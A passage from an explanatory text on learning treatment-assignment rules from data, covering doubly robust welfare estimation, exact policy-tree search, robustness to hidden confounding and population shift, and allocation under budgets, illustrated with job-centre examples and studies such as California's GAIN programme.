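with $\sigma^2(x)$ the variance that remains in the outcome after accounting for the characteristics. The guarantee therefore depends on how unpredictable the outcome is and how lopsided the past decisions were. The denominator makes the fraction 4 times $\sigma^2$ when caseworkers in effect tossed a coin, 6.25 times when they sent 80% of people, and 21 times when they sent 95%.

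Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound instead depends on the full range of possible outcomes divided by the smallest assignment probability. One very high earner can widen the range greatly without changing the variance much, so their bound can be far too pessimistic. Athey and Wager also prove that when effects are small enough to be hard to detect, no method can guarantee regret below about $0.33\sqrt{v S^*/n}$. Their upper bound on regret is about 180 times this lower bound.

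The formula is still of little use for planning a study. With treatment assigned by coin toss, a yes-or-no outcome, small effects and a linear score in two characteristics, the bound falls below the worst conceivable regret only with more than 10,800 people. That is fewer than the 73,000 for plain EWM, but the new bound holds only "in large samples", with no size specified in the theorem, whereas Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound holds at any sample size.

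The doubly robust score may not be needed to estimate the welfare of one fixed rule, because weighting with well-estimated probabilities can be just as precise in large samples. But a search compares many rules, so all of their estimates must be good at once. Athey and Wager show that, with the doubly robust score, the product of errors stays small for every rule in the class simultaneously, and they doubt that one could show the same for plain weighting.

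### When people choose, and when the treatment is an amount

The same recipe works for other kinds of data, provided that a suitable score exists. Suppose a centre draws lots for places, but some winners stay away and some losers find a place elsewhere. The lottery is then an **instrument**, meaning something that shifts who gets the treatment and affects the outcome in no other way. Let $Z$ be 1 for winners, $z(x)$ the chance of winning, and $\Delta(x)$ the amount by which winning raises the chance of taking the course. The weight on the prediction error becomes

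$$\frac{1}{\Delta(x)} \cdot \frac{Z - z(x)}{z(x)\,(1 - z(x))}.$$

If 60% of winners and 10% of losers take the course, $\Delta$ is 0.5 and every weight doubles. If winning barely changes who takes the course, the weights become very large and the guarantee no longer applies. Athey and Wager also have to assume that the course has the same effect on people who take it only because they won the lottery as on others with the same characteristics. A centre that will keep offering places people can decline can avoid both problems by treating the offer itself as the treatment, as Kitagawa and Tetenov did with eligibility for job training.

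The other extension covers treatments that come in amounts, such as a price, a benefit or hours of tuition. The rule decides who should get slightly more. The score uses the slope of the outcome model, and the correction uses the slope of the density $f$ of past amounts given the characteristics:

$$\hat\Gamma_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial t}\hat m(X_i, T_i) - \frac{\partial}{\partial t}\log \hat f(T_i \mid X_i)\,\big(Y_i - \hat m(X_i, T_i)\big).$$

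Slopes are hard to estimate. Athey and Wager's (2021) *Supplement to "Policy Learning with Observational Data"* tested the method on simulated prices and purchases for 600 to 16,200 people. The doubly robust estimate of the average slope beat both weighting and the outcome model at every sample size, and the learned rules improved as the data grew. But the actual errors were 2.5 to 8 times as large as the standard errors implied, so the confidence intervals were badly misleading. In the harder of the two designs, the errors were still five times as large with 16,200 people.

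### Policy trees

For decision trees, Zhou and colleagues give two exact methods for the search in step 5. They found that the first, a mixed-integer programme like the one for linear rules, could handle only small problems. The second searches through the trees directly, and the free R package policytree implements it.

A tree of depth 1 divides people using one question, such as whether they earned less than some amount, and a tree of depth 2 uses two questions in turn. For depth 2, the search tries every possible first question, which means every characteristic with every cut-off that separates two people in the sample. For each first question, it finds the best second question for each of the two resulting groups. Sorting people by a characteristic and keeping running totals of their scores makes this last step quick.

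Ordinary tree-growing methods are much faster than an exact search because they choose the first question that helps most by itself and never revisit it, but this can fail badly. In a simulation by Athey and Wager that uses an instrument, the treatment adds half a point if two characteristics are both above average or both below, and subtracts half a point otherwise. Splitting on either characteristic alone gains nothing, so a method that looks one step ahead cannot identify the right first question. The exact search considers both questions together, but its trees began to find the right splits reliably only with somewhere between 2,000 and 4,000 people.

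With $p$ characteristics, $n$ people, $d$ treatments and depth $k$, the running time is proportional to

$$p^k n^k (\log n + d) + p\,n \log n .$$

According to GRF Labs' guide to the package, doubling the number of people makes a depth-2 search take about four times as long. Each extra level multiplies the time by roughly $pn$, the number of characteristics times the number of people. With 28 characteristics and 19,170 people, all with different values, $pn$ is about 537,000, so if depth 2 took a minute, depth 3 would take about a year.

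An analyst can get round this in several ways, each with a drawback. GRF Labs recommends rounding characteristics such as earnings, because only distinct values create new cut-offs. R Documentation's *Fit a policy with exact tree search* describes an option to try only some of the possible cut-offs, such as every tenth. For deeper trees, the package's source file *R/hybrid_policy_tree.R* describes a hybrid method that finds the best depth-2 tree, keeps only its first question, and fits a new depth-2 tree on each side. The result has depth 3 but may not be the best tree of that depth.

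Trees also make it easy to choose between several treatments. Each person gets one score for each option $a$:

$$\hat\Gamma_i(a) = \hat m(X_i, a) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{T_i = a\}}{\hat e_a(X_i)}\,\big(Y_i - \hat m(X_i, a)\big).$$

Suppose a job seeker's predicted chance of finding work is 0.3 with no help, 0.4 with coaching and 0.5 with a course. The person had a 50% chance of getting the course, took it and found work. The scores for the three options are 0.3, 0.4 and $0.5 + (1 - 0.5)/0.5 = 1.5$. Each branch of the tree ends in one of the options, and the search looks for the tree whose assigned options have the highest total score. More options make the problem harder, since regret grows with the number of treatments as well as with the depth of the tree. A short list also has a practical advantage, according to Gutman and colleagues, because with many options some will have very few people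 in the data.

### A convex alternative

An analyst can avoid exact search by turning the task into one that standard software solves quickly. Maximising the total score is equivalent to minimising weighted errors in a classification problem, where each person's label is "treat" if their score is positive and "do not treat" if it is negative, and their weight is the size of the score. **Outcome-weighted learning**, which Yingqi Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2012, takes this approach with plain inverse-probability weights and replaces the count of weighted errors with the hinge loss, the penalty that support vector machines use. For a person with weight $w$, label $h$ (1 or −1) and eligibility score $f(x)$, the penalty is $w \max\{0,\, 1 - h f(x)\}$. This makes the problem convex, so an algorithm cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the global one.

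The drawback is that the hinge loss depends on how far a person is from the cut-off, while welfare doesn't. Suppose three equally large groups have been out of work for 0, 1 and 5 years, and a course changes their chance of a job by +5, −4 and +2 percentage points. The centre can use only one cut-off. The best rule treats only the newly unemployed, which gives 5 extra jobs per 300 people. But this rule has a high hinge loss, because it puts the people with five years out of work far on the wrong side of the cut-off. The rule with the lowest hinge loss treats everyone, which gives 3 extra jobs, and more data would not change that.

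A very flexible rule would avoid the problem, since it could treat the first and third groups and leave out the second. But public bodies usually want a simple rule, and when the class of rules is restricted, the method may not find the best rule in it. Athey and Wager note that the 2012 guarantee for outcome-weighted learning shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$, and that their own theorem covers only methods that solve the original optimisation problem exactly or very nearly.

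### California's welfare-to-work programme

Athey and Wager tried their method on Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme that began in 1986 and gave welfare recipients education and help finding a job. Between 1988 and 1993 a randomly chosen group could join at once, while the rest had to wait until 1993. Researchers followed everyone's earnings for nine years.

The data cover 28 characteristics of 19,170 people in four counties. Each county ran its own lottery, and the share of people who could join immediately ranged from 50% to 86%. Average earnings in the control groups ranged from \$640 to \$1,040 a quarter. Pooling the counties and ignoring where people lived therefore creates an observational study with real confounding but known true assignment probabilities.

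| Estimate of the programme's average effect | Dollars per quarter | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple difference between the two groups | 208 | 28 |
| Doubly robust, probabilities estimated from the characteristics | 141 | 26 |
| Doubly robust, true county probabilities | 146 | 28 |

Adjustment removed all of the visible bias, but this was a fairly easy test. The confounding came only from differences between counties, which 28 characteristics, including ten quarters of earlier earnings, can largely capture. A caseworker's private impression of each person would be harder to adjust for.

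Athey and Wager then looked for treatment rules, adjusting for race, ethnicity, age and gender but not letting the rules use them. White registrants were more likely than others to get a place (81% against 76%) and earned more in the control group, so leaving these characteristics out of the adjustment could have biased the scores. Athey and Wager set the cost of treatment at \$140 a quarter, about equal to its average effect. At that cost, treating everyone has almost no net benefit, so only targeting can produce a sizeable gain.

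They learned each rule on nine tenths of the people and tested it on the remaining tenth, in rotation. Their measure is the difference in outcomes between following a rule and doing the opposite, which is twice the gain over assigning each person by coin toss. The table reports half this difference, in dollars per registrant per year after costs.

| Rule | Gain over a coin toss, estimated probabilities | Gain over a coin toss, true probabilities |
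|---|---|---|
| Treat if a causal forest's estimated effect exceeds the cost | \$154 | \$126 |
| Plain weighting, one-question tree | \$130 | \$96 |
| Plain weighting, two-question tree | \$86 | \$58 |
| Doubly robust, one-question tree | \$136 | \$100 |
| Doubly robust, two-question tree | \$182 | \$160 |

The standard errors are \$52 in the first column and \$56 in the second. With plain weighting, the two-question tree did worse than the one-question tree, although it can represent any one-question rule. It seems to have used the extra flexibility to fit noise. With doubly robust scores, the two-question tree did better. Without the county probabilities, an analyst would have ranked the rules correctly but overstated each gain by \$22 to \$36 a year.

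The data give good evidence that the two-question tree beats a coin toss, but much weaker evidence that it beats the causal forest, which is ahead of every other tree. The gap between the two is \$34 with the true probabilities, and the paper gives no standard error for it. The 2018 draft by Athey and Wager, which used different software to search for trees, put the two at \$162 and \$160 on the same data. It also put the two-question tree with plain weighting at \$110 instead of \$58. One dataset does not settle the ranking of the methods when the choice of software can change a result by \$52.

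The rules were only moderately stable. According to the draft, the best one-question tree treats high-school graduates. When the researchers repeated the search ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the people each time, six searches gave that rule and four gave a rule that treats people with children. The two-question tree treats graduates among registrants who had earnings three quarters before the lottery (roughly 75% of registrants), and people with children among the rest. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* objects that rules of this kind, which maximise average earnings, tend to pass over people with less schooling or longer unemployment who might also benefit substantially.

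## Guarding against hidden confounding, thin overlap and a changed population

Suppose half of a group of job seekers are motivated, but the files contain no information about motivation. Within a year, 60% of the motivated people and 20% of the others find work, whether or not they take the course. Caseworkers favour the motivated, who make up 75% of the people on the course and 25% of those off it. The share in work is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% on the course and 30% off it. The course has no effect, but comparing the two groups in the files would suggest a gain of 20 percentage points.

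The files for group B show the same two shares, but there the course does add 20 points. No analysis of the files, doubly robust or not, can distinguish the two cases. An analyst can still work out how strong the hidden selection would have to be to overturn a decision, and then choose a rule that holds up under any weaker selection.

### Putting a limit on hidden selection

In the example, half of everyone took the course, so the files give each person even odds of taking it. Among people who find work, however, 62.5% took the course, which is odds of 1.67 to 1. A **sensitivity model** limits how far apart these odds can be. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, write $e$ for the estimated probability that a person got the treatment they actually got, and $e^*$ for the true probability once we also know how that person fares under it. They assume

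$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{e^*/(1-e^*)}{e/(1-e)} \le \Gamma .$$

With $\Gamma = 1$ there is no hidden confounding. The example needs $\Gamma = 5/3$.

The limit on the odds also limits each person's weight, which must lie between $1 + (1/e - 1)/\Gamma$ and $1 + \Gamma(1/e - 1)$. With even odds and $\Gamma = 5/3$, each person counts as between 1.6 and 2.67 people, instead of exactly 2. The weights least favourable to the course give 1.6 to people on it who found work and 2.4 to those who didn't, since the average must stay at 2. That lowers the share in work with the course from 50% to 40%. The same method raises the share without it from 30% to 40%, so the effect is zero. The weights most favourable to the course give an effect of 36 points, so the files are consistent with any effect from 0 to 36 points.

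Kallus and Zhou pick the weights first and rescale them afterwards, which gives a slightly wider range, with a lower end of −4 points here. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) makes the same assumption and aims for the tightest range that assumption allows.

### A rule that has to beat current practice

Kallus and Zhou compare every rule with a baseline, usually current practice. For each rule they find the weights, within the limits, that make it look worst against the baseline, then choose the rule whose worst-case gain is largest. The baseline's gain over itself is always zero, so if the policy class contains the baseline and $\Gamma$ is large enough, the chosen rule does no worse than current practice, apart from a sampling error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

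Suppose the job centre will close its course unless the evidence supports keeping it, so the baseline is to treat nobody. With unlimited files and the bound applied to each group separately, the choice depends on $\Gamma$ as follows.

| Γ | Groups sent on the course | Extra jobs per 400 people if there is no hidden selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.32 | A, B and C | 37 |
| 1.32 to 1.5 | A and B | 25 |
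| 1.5 to 1.67 | B | 20 |
| Above 1.67 | Nobody | 0 |

The last column shows what is lost by being cautious. Group C drops out before group A, even though C's estimated effect is more than twice as large, because hidden selection of a given strength distorts a probability near 50% by more percentage points than one near 10%.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves more generally that, without limits on the policy class, the best rule by this standard keeps the baseline decision wherever the range of possible effects includes zero. If the centre's default were to send everyone on the course, the method would take group D off it only for $\Gamma$ below 1.1. With the same files and $\Gamma = 2$, the method would send everybody on the course under this default and nobody under the other. Keeping the baseline in doubtful cases is reasonable if earlier evidence supports the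 current practice, as in much of medicine, but hard to defend if the current practice is only a habit.

Kallus and Zhou applied the method to hormone therapy after the menopause. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, ran an observational study alongside a randomised trial. In the observational study, women on the therapy had 40–50% less coronary heart disease, but the researchers stopped the trial's hormone therapy arm early because the disease had become more common in it. Kallus and Zhou learned rules from 48,458 women in the observational study and tested them on 13,594 women in the trial. Their outcome combined blood pressure with an artificial, adjustable bonus for treatment, which stood for its known benefits.

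With a small bonus, the robust rule avoided the harm that ordinary weighting caused, but it could not improve on treating nobody. With a moderate bonus, it beat treating nobody for some values of $\Gamma$, while the ordinary methods still did harm. With a large bonus, when the treatment was good for almost everyone, the robust rule treated too few people and ordinary weighting did better.

An analyst cannot learn $\Gamma$ from the data. Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out each recorded characteristic in turn to see how much the estimated odds change. In the hormone data, most omissions changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, although age mattered more. An analyst who believes that nothing hidden matters more than those characteristics could set $\Gamma$ near 1.2. This would be optimistic at the job centre, where motivation alone required a $\Gamma$ of 1.67 in the example.

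### When some people were almost never treated

Suppose the caseworkers sent only 2% of group D on the course. Each of those people then has a weight of 50, so one lucky job offer can change the rule. The usual remedy is **trimming**, which means either capping the weights or dropping such people from the analysis. Capping can cause a large bias. If the analyst treats every probability below 10% as 10%, plain weighting puts the share of group D in work with the course at 78% × 0.02/0.10 = 15.6%, so a 2-point loss looks like a 64-point one. With the doubly robust score, the cap affects only the correction for prediction errors, but the estimate then depends mostly on the outcome model. Dropping the group avoids this bias but leaves no evidence for changing how the centre treats it.

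Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) warn in *Policy learning "without" overlap* that capping can add considerable bias, and propose **pessimistic learning** instead. For each rule they compute the estimated welfare $\hat W(\pi)$ and an error margin $R(\pi)$, which is wide when the rule makes decisions that are rare in the data, and they choose the rule with the largest $\hat W(\pi) - R(\pi)$. If one rule has an estimated gain of 12 ± 9 points and another has 8 ± 2, empirical welfare maximisation selects the first, while pessimistic learning selects the second because 8 − 2 is larger than 12 − 9.

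If the margins hold for all rules at once, then for the chosen rule $\hat\pi$ and the best rule $\pi^*$

$$W(\hat\pi) \ge \hat W(\hat\pi) - R(\hat\pi) \ge \hat W(\pi^*) - R(\pi^*) \ge W(\pi^*) - 2R(\pi^*).$$

Regret is therefore at most twice the margin of the best rule. The bound for empirical welfare maximisation instead uses the largest error over the whole class, so a bad rule with little data behind it can ruin the result. With pessimism, the data need to cover only the best rule's decisions.

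The method favours options that past decision-makers chose often. If the data cover two options equally well, the margins cancel and the method picks the one with the higher estimate. If one option is rare, the method comes close to requiring a statistically significant gain before adopting it, so it may never adopt a good option that was seldom tried. Jin and colleagues also assume known assignment probabilities and no hidden confounding. These assumptions suit experiments and automated systems that log their own probabilities, but not caseworkers' files.

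### Extrapolating from a fixed rule

Many public rules leave no overlap. If everyone unemployed for ten months or more gets the course and nobody else does, every assignment probability is 0 or 1. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) assumes a limit on how quickly outcomes can change from one kind of person to the next, and moves the cut-off only as far as that limit justifies.

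Suppose 46% of people who have been out of work for ten months find a job with the course, and the analyst assumes that this share changes by at most 2 percentage points a month. Then at least 44% of people at nine months would find work with the course, and at least 42% at eight months. If 41% at nine months and 43% at eight months find work without it, the centre can safely extend the course to nine months but not to eight. In a simulated example by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the best possible rule raised welfare by 4.2% and the safe rule by 2.5%.

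The result depends on the assumed limit of 2 points a month, which cannot be checked from the files because nobody at nine months took the course. The guarantee fails if the limit is too tight, and the cut-off never moves if it is too loose.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin. When a judge there decides whether to release someone after an arrest, a scoring system adds up points for factors such as earlier convictions and flags anyone with 4 or more points as a risk for violent crime. An experiment with 1,891 first-arrest cases randomised whether the judge saw the system's output. This measures the effect of the existing scores, but everyone with 5 points was flagged, so the experiment provides no direct evidence on a different cut-off.

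If a new violent offence is between 1 and 11 times as bad as an unnecessary flag, the safe rule raises the cut-off to 6 points and removes 95% of the flags. If it is more than 11 times as bad, the rule does not change. A switch at 11 implies that the worst case without a flag was about 9 percentage points worse than the worst case with one, which is a wide margin given that only 5.8% of all cases led to a new violent offence. Many people would consider a violent offence more than 11 times as bad as a flag, and for them the rule would not change.

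The finding also depends on counting the flag as a cost. When Ben-Michael and colleagues put the cost on the judge's decision to demand cash bail, which flags are meant to influence, they found no change that was safe at any level of statistical confidence. They found the same for the table that turns the other scores into a bail recommendation. The estimated effects of the system on judges and defendants in the experiment were small, and 1,891 cases were too few to measure such effects well.

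### When the rule moves to new people

A rule learned in one town may be used in another, or in the same town five years later. The easiest case is when the mix of people changes but the treatment effect for each kind of person does not. **Reweighting** then multiplies each person's score by the share of that kind of person in the new population divided by their share in the old one. This requires data on who is in the new population, and every kind of person in it must also appear in the original data.

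Reweighting often makes no difference. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) points out that when the policy class is unrestricted, the best rule gives each kind of person the right treatment, however many of them there are. The mix of people matters when the rule must treat different kinds alike. The job centre's single question cannot separate groups C and D, and treating both is worthwhile if the groups are equally large. In a town with 10 people from group C and 90 from group D, treating both would result in 0.6 fewer jobs. The mix also matters when places are limited, because it determines how far down the ranking the places go.

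If nobody knows what the new population will be, a **distributionally robust** rule maximises the worst-case welfare over all populations within some distance of the old one. Suppose the job centre must treat everyone or no one, and the four groups are equally large now. If any group's share could double, the worst mix for treating everyone is half A and half D, where it still gains 1.5 points. If D's share could exceed 71%, treating everyone might lose jobs, so the robust choice is to treat no one. That choice would give up 35 jobs per 400 people if the mix stayed the same.

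Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, does this with doubly robust scores, and proves that worst-case regret can shrink about as fast as regret does for ordinary methods. The theory assumes that only people's characteristics change, not the effects given those characteristics. Mandal's test is much harsher, using simulated data modelled on California's welfare-to-work programme, in which the programme helps better-educated people more in the three training counties but less in the three test counties. One version of the robust method still clearly beat empirical welfare maximisation in some test counties. The theory does not cover such reversals, so it does not explain this encouraging result. Mandal also leaves open how the analyst should choose the distance.

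Adjaho and Christensen (2022), in *Externally Valid Policy Choice*, criticise common measures of the distance between populations for comparing only how frequent each kind of person is. Suppose an experiment with school grants includes no children who live ten miles from a school. By those measures, a population with such children is infinitely far away, so the robust rule never guards against it. They instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people's characteristics and outcomes would have to move to turn one population into the other. When outcomes have no upper or lower limit, this distance equals the largest possible change in the average treatment effect, which makes it easy to interpret.

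This lets an analyst choose the distance from data. Adjaho and Christensen use an experiment that offered business training to women who run small firms in rural Kenya. Training raised profits by 157 shillings after a year. Profits of untrained firms drifted by about 13 shillings a year, which suggests a distance of about 50, or a third of the effect, over the four years before anyone could act on the results.

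They also prove that if outcomes change but characteristics don't, the worst case lowers the welfare of every rule by the same amount, so the rule that was best before is still best. If characteristics can change too, a rule is fragile when people just on either side of its cut-off have large treatment effects, because a small change in their characteristics puts them on the wrong side. In one of their invented populations, the best targeted rule does worse than both treating everyone and treating no one once the change is large enough. As the change grows, the robust rule for that population first moves the cut-off a little and then treats everyone.

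Kido (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance*, reports an application in which a robust rule outperformed the ordinary one in the new population. There is still little evidence that such rules help in practice.

### When one person's treatment affects another

All these methods still assume no spillovers. When that assumption fails, as it did in the French experiment on job-search help, both the total gain and the ranking of groups can change. For example, if displacement cuts group B's gain from 20 jobs to 12, while group C gains 12 jobs without displacing anyone, B no longer ranks above C.

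When treating one person affects others, an analyst who wants to target treatment needs to know who affects whom and has to make simplifying assumptions about how. A common one is that a person's outcome depends only on their own treatment and on how many of their contacts are treated. Even then, overlap is much harder to achieve. If a coin toss decides each person's treatment, someone with four contacts has a 1 in 32 chance of being untreated while all four are treated, and with ten contacts the chance of this falls to 1 in 2,048. People who influence each other also do not provide independent evidence, so the number of separate towns or classrooms matters more than the number of people.

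Viviano's *Policy Targeting under Network Interference* (2019) develops estimates of welfare and targeting rules for this setting, taking the network as given. Chen and You (2026), in *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments*, study decisions that change the network itself, such as a teacher's seating plan. Twenty pupils can be paired in about 655 million ways, so no experiment can try more than a tiny share of them. Chen and You therefore model how sitting together changes the chance of a friendship, and separately how friendships affect results. In the simplest version, the gain from seating two pupils together is the increase in their chance of becoming friends times the value of the friendship. Raising the chance of a friendship worth 2 test points from 10% to 40% gains 0.6 points, while raising the chance of one worth 5 points from 70% to 75% gains only 0.25. Standard matching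 software then finds the best set of pairs.

They fitted such models to an experiment in Hungarian schools that seated pupils at random. The plan that maximised the number of friendships was predicted to leave lower-achieving pupils with fewer high-achieving friends than random seating would. A plan designed to give those pupils more high-achieving friends was predicted to do so and also to increase the total number of friendships. No school has tried either plan, and because the models are used in place of overlap in the data, any error in them directly affects the choice of plan.

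## Estimating effects first and allocating under a budget

Chen and You estimated the gain from each pair of pupils before choosing the pairs. A **plug-in rule** applies the same approach to individuals. The analyst estimates the treatment effect for each kind of person, ranks people by the estimate, and assigns places from the top until the places run out or the estimated effect falls to zero. The estimates rest on the usual assumptions, but once the analyst has them, allocating places only requires sorting.

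### From a budget to a cut-off

Bhattacharya and Dupas (2008), in *Inferring Welfare Maximizing Treatment Assignment under Budget Constraints*, studied a budget that covers only a share $K$ of the population. Their paper appeared in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2012. The problem is

$$\max_\pi E[\pi(X)\,\tau(X)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[\pi(X)] \le K.$$

Take any rule that treats someone from group A, with an effect of 5 points, and leaves out someone from group C, with an effect of 12. Moving the place costs nothing and adds 7 points. A rule can be the best only if no such move remains, so everyone it treats must have at least as large an effect as everyone it leaves out. The best rule therefore has a single cut-off $t$:

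$$\pi^*(x) = 1 \text{ if } \tau(x) > t, \qquad \pi^*(x) = 0 \text{ if } \tau(x) < t,$$

where $t$ is the value at which the places run out, or zero if there are more places than people who benefit. A lottery settles ties at the cut-off.

With 150 places, the job centre treats all of group B and half of group C, for 26 extra jobs. The cut-off is group C's 12 points, so one more place would add 0.12 jobs. With 250 places the cut-off falls to group A's 5 points, and with 350 places 50 stay empty. The same list also gives the smallest budget that achieves a given gain, such as 150 places for 26 extra jobs. Bhattacharya and Dupas estimate this budget too.

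They applied the method to an experiment with subsidies for anti-malaria bednets in western Kenya. Allocating the subsidies by wealth, the presence of children and ownership of a bank account could raise subsidy use by about 17 percentage points compared with random allocation, and by about 9 points compared with allocation by wealth alone. Wealth alone therefore accounted for nearly half of the gain over random allocation.

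### When some people cost more to treat

Suppose the course costs \$2,000 per person in group B, whose members need more tuition, and \$1,000 in group C. The job centre has \$200,000.

| Group | Effect | Cost per person | Extra jobs per \$100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20 points | \$2,000 | 10 |
| C | 12 points | \$1,000 | 12 |

Ranking by effect spends the whole budget on group B and gains 20 jobs. Treating C first gains 12 jobs with half the budget, and spending the rest on 50 people from B gains another 10, for a total of 22. The argument about moving places also applies to moving dollars, so the best rule ranks people by effect per dollar.

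Often nobody knows the cost in advance. Kalashnov, Munro and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs*, give the example of intensive care. One type of patient gains 10 percentage points in the chance of survival and stays 20 days, while another gains 5 points and stays 5 days. With 100 beds, treating only the first type saves half a life a day, and treating only the second saves one. They prove that the best rule ranks people by

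$$q(x) = \frac{E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x]}{E[C(1) - C(0) \mid X = x]},$$

where $C(1)$ and $C(0)$ are the costs with and without treatment, and treats people down to a cut-off.

Averaging each person's ratio of effect to cost can rank groups differently from dividing average effect by average cost. Suppose the course raises the chance of employment by 10 percentage points for two kinds of people. One kind always costs \$1,000 to train, while the other costs \$100 half of the time and \$2,900 otherwise. The average ratio is about five times as high for the second kind, because of the cheap cases. But training 100 people of that kind costs \$150,000 on average, against \$100,000 for the same 10 jobs among the first.

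The ratio $q(x)$ has the same form as an estimate from a lottery that people can ignore, where the analyst divides the effect of winning on employment by its effect on attendance. Kalashnov and colleagues point out that software for such lotteries, including a version of the causal forest, can therefore estimate $q(x)$ if the analyst enters the treatment as the lottery variable and the cost as the attendance variable.

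The ranking does not depend on the budget, so a larger budget never removes anyone already selected. If estimated costs turn out to be wrong, the body can still work down the list and stop when the money runs out. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (Cerulli, 2026) cites a proof by Sun that no statistical rule can guarantee both near-maximal welfare and spending within the budget across a wide range of situations.

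### A budget and a minimum number of people

Ministries often require a programme to reach a minimum number of people. Cerulli adds such a minimum to the budget and shows that the best rule treats a person when

$$\tau(x) - \lambda\,c(x) + \nu \ge 0,$$

where $c(x)$ is the cost of treating the person, $\lambda$ is the gain from one more dollar of budget, and $\nu$ is the welfare lost for each person added to the minimum.

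Suppose the course costs \$1,000 in every group except B, and the ministry wants at least 170 people on it. The plan above reaches only 150. The best way to reach 170 is to take 20 places from group B and spend the \$40,000 saved on 40 people from group A, which lowers the gain from 22 jobs to 20. Each added person lowers the gain by 0.1 jobs, so $\nu = 0.10$, and another \$1,000 would now add 0.15 jobs.

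Working down the list by effect per dollar fails here because the first 170 people, all of group C and 70 from group B, would cost \$240,000. The method finds no affordable plan, although one exists. Cerulli shows that serious errors arise only when costs vary and the minimum forces the body to treat more people than it otherwise would. For those cases he proposes trying different values of $\lambda$ and scoring each person by effect minus $\lambda$ times cost. For each value, his method takes the required number of people with the highest scores, then adds others with positive scores as long as the budget allows. In simulations with very uneven costs, this came close to the exact optimum.

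A minimum can also force a public body to do harm. If the ministry required at least 360 participants and paid for them all, at least 60 would come from group D, and about one fewer of them would have a job than without the course.

### Where the estimates come from

The simplest way to estimate effects is to fit one outcome model on treated people and another on untreated people, then subtract the predictions. Both models fit whatever predicts the outcome, whether or not it changes the effect. Age, for example, may strongly predict who finds work without changing the effect of the course. But each model estimates the influence of age with its own error, and the difference between these errors looks like an effect that varies with age.

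The **X-learner** starts with the same two models and uses each to predict the missing outcomes of the other group. Suppose the models put group B's chance of a job at 50% with the course and 30% without. A person who took the course and found work gets an imputed effect of $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$, and a person who neither took the course nor found work gets $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$. The X-learner then fits one model to the imputed effects of treated people and another to those of untreated people, and averages the two with weights based on the assignment probability. If only 5% of people took the course, most of the weight goes to the model for treated people, because their missing outcomes were predicted by a model fitted to far more data.

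A basic causal forest compares treated with untreated people inside each final group of its trees, without fitting outcome models. All of these methods can produce rules too complicated for a caseworker to apply by hand. Their flexibility also makes it easy to overstate their gains, as the implausibly high estimate for flexible regression in the job-training experiment showed.

### How accurate the estimates must be

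A plug-in rule uses the estimates only to decide who is above the cut-off. Casacuberta and Hardt (2026), in *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates*, work out how much data can be saved by not estimating every effect accurately. They consider $M$ groups, such as schools or age brackets, with effects between 0 and 1 and a budget to treat only some of them. Estimating every effect to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $M/\varepsilon^2$ observations, but finding an allocation that achieves at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the best possible total effect usually takes only on the order of $M/\varepsilon$.

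Suppose every estimate is within $h$ of the true effect. The estimated cut-off is then also within $h$ of the true one, so mistakes are possible only for groups whose true effects are within $2h$ of the true cut-off. Treating the wrong one of two such groups loses at most $4h$. If the effects are spread fairly evenly, the number of such groups is also proportional to $h$, so the total loss is proportional to $h^2$. An accuracy of about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is therefore enough to keep the loss to about $\varepsilon$, and that takes about $1/\varepsilon$ observations per group.

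With $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this means 1,000 observations instead of 10,000, and Casacuberta and Hardt recommend $M/\varepsilon$ as a rule of thumb. But these figures leave out the constants, and being 95% confident about all 100 groups at once requires multiplying both by about 8. If the effects are evenly spread and the budget covers half of the groups, even the paper's tightest calculation requires about 44,000 observations to guarantee the result. The support for the rule of thumb therefore comes from experiments rather than the theorem.

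The theorem also requires a smoothness condition: any range of effects at least $2h$ wide must contain at most a fixed multiple of the number of groups it would contain if the effects were evenly spread. Bell-shaped distributions usually satisfy this. The condition fails if half of the groups have an effect of 0.48 and half 0.52, because coarse estimates are not precise enough to separate the two halves. In that case, however, choosing groups at random already achieves 96% of the best total, and about 3% more places would raise that to 99%. A body with some freedom over its budget can also move the cut-off to a point with few groups nearby.

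Casacuberta and Hardt tested the idea on data from five randomised trials.

| Trial | Treatment | People in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee schools | Small kindergarten classes | 3,712 |
| Very poor households in India | One-time capital grant | 864 |
| National Supported Work | Job training | 722 |
| Chronic headache | Acupuncture | 301 |
| Sore throat after surgery | Licorice gargle | 233 |

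They grouped people in several ways, for example by school, age or earlier earnings. They took each group's effect in the full data as the truth, rescaled the effects to between 0 and 1, and simulated new samples. When they used the sample sizes from their formula, including the factor for confidence, the allocation missed its target for fewer than 5% of budgets on average. Adding one more group made up the shortfall every time.

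Estimating effects is much easier in these simulations than in a real trial, because each simulated observation is a noisy reading of the rescaled effect itself, while a real participant shows only one outcome, with or without the treatment. The job centre's effects span 22 points, so an accuracy of 0.1 on the rescaled range means 2.2 points. A standard error of that size takes about 2,000 people per group in a real trial, but at most 25 simulated observations. The "true" effects are also rough, since a group needed only three treated and three untreated people. These problems do not undermine the argument about the cut-off, but the sample sizes do not apply to a real trial.

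### Finding the best rule or just a better one

Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, also argue that finding the best rule often requires more data than is available. They compare it with the easier problems of finding a rule that beats both treating everyone and treating nobody, and of determining whether such a rule exists.

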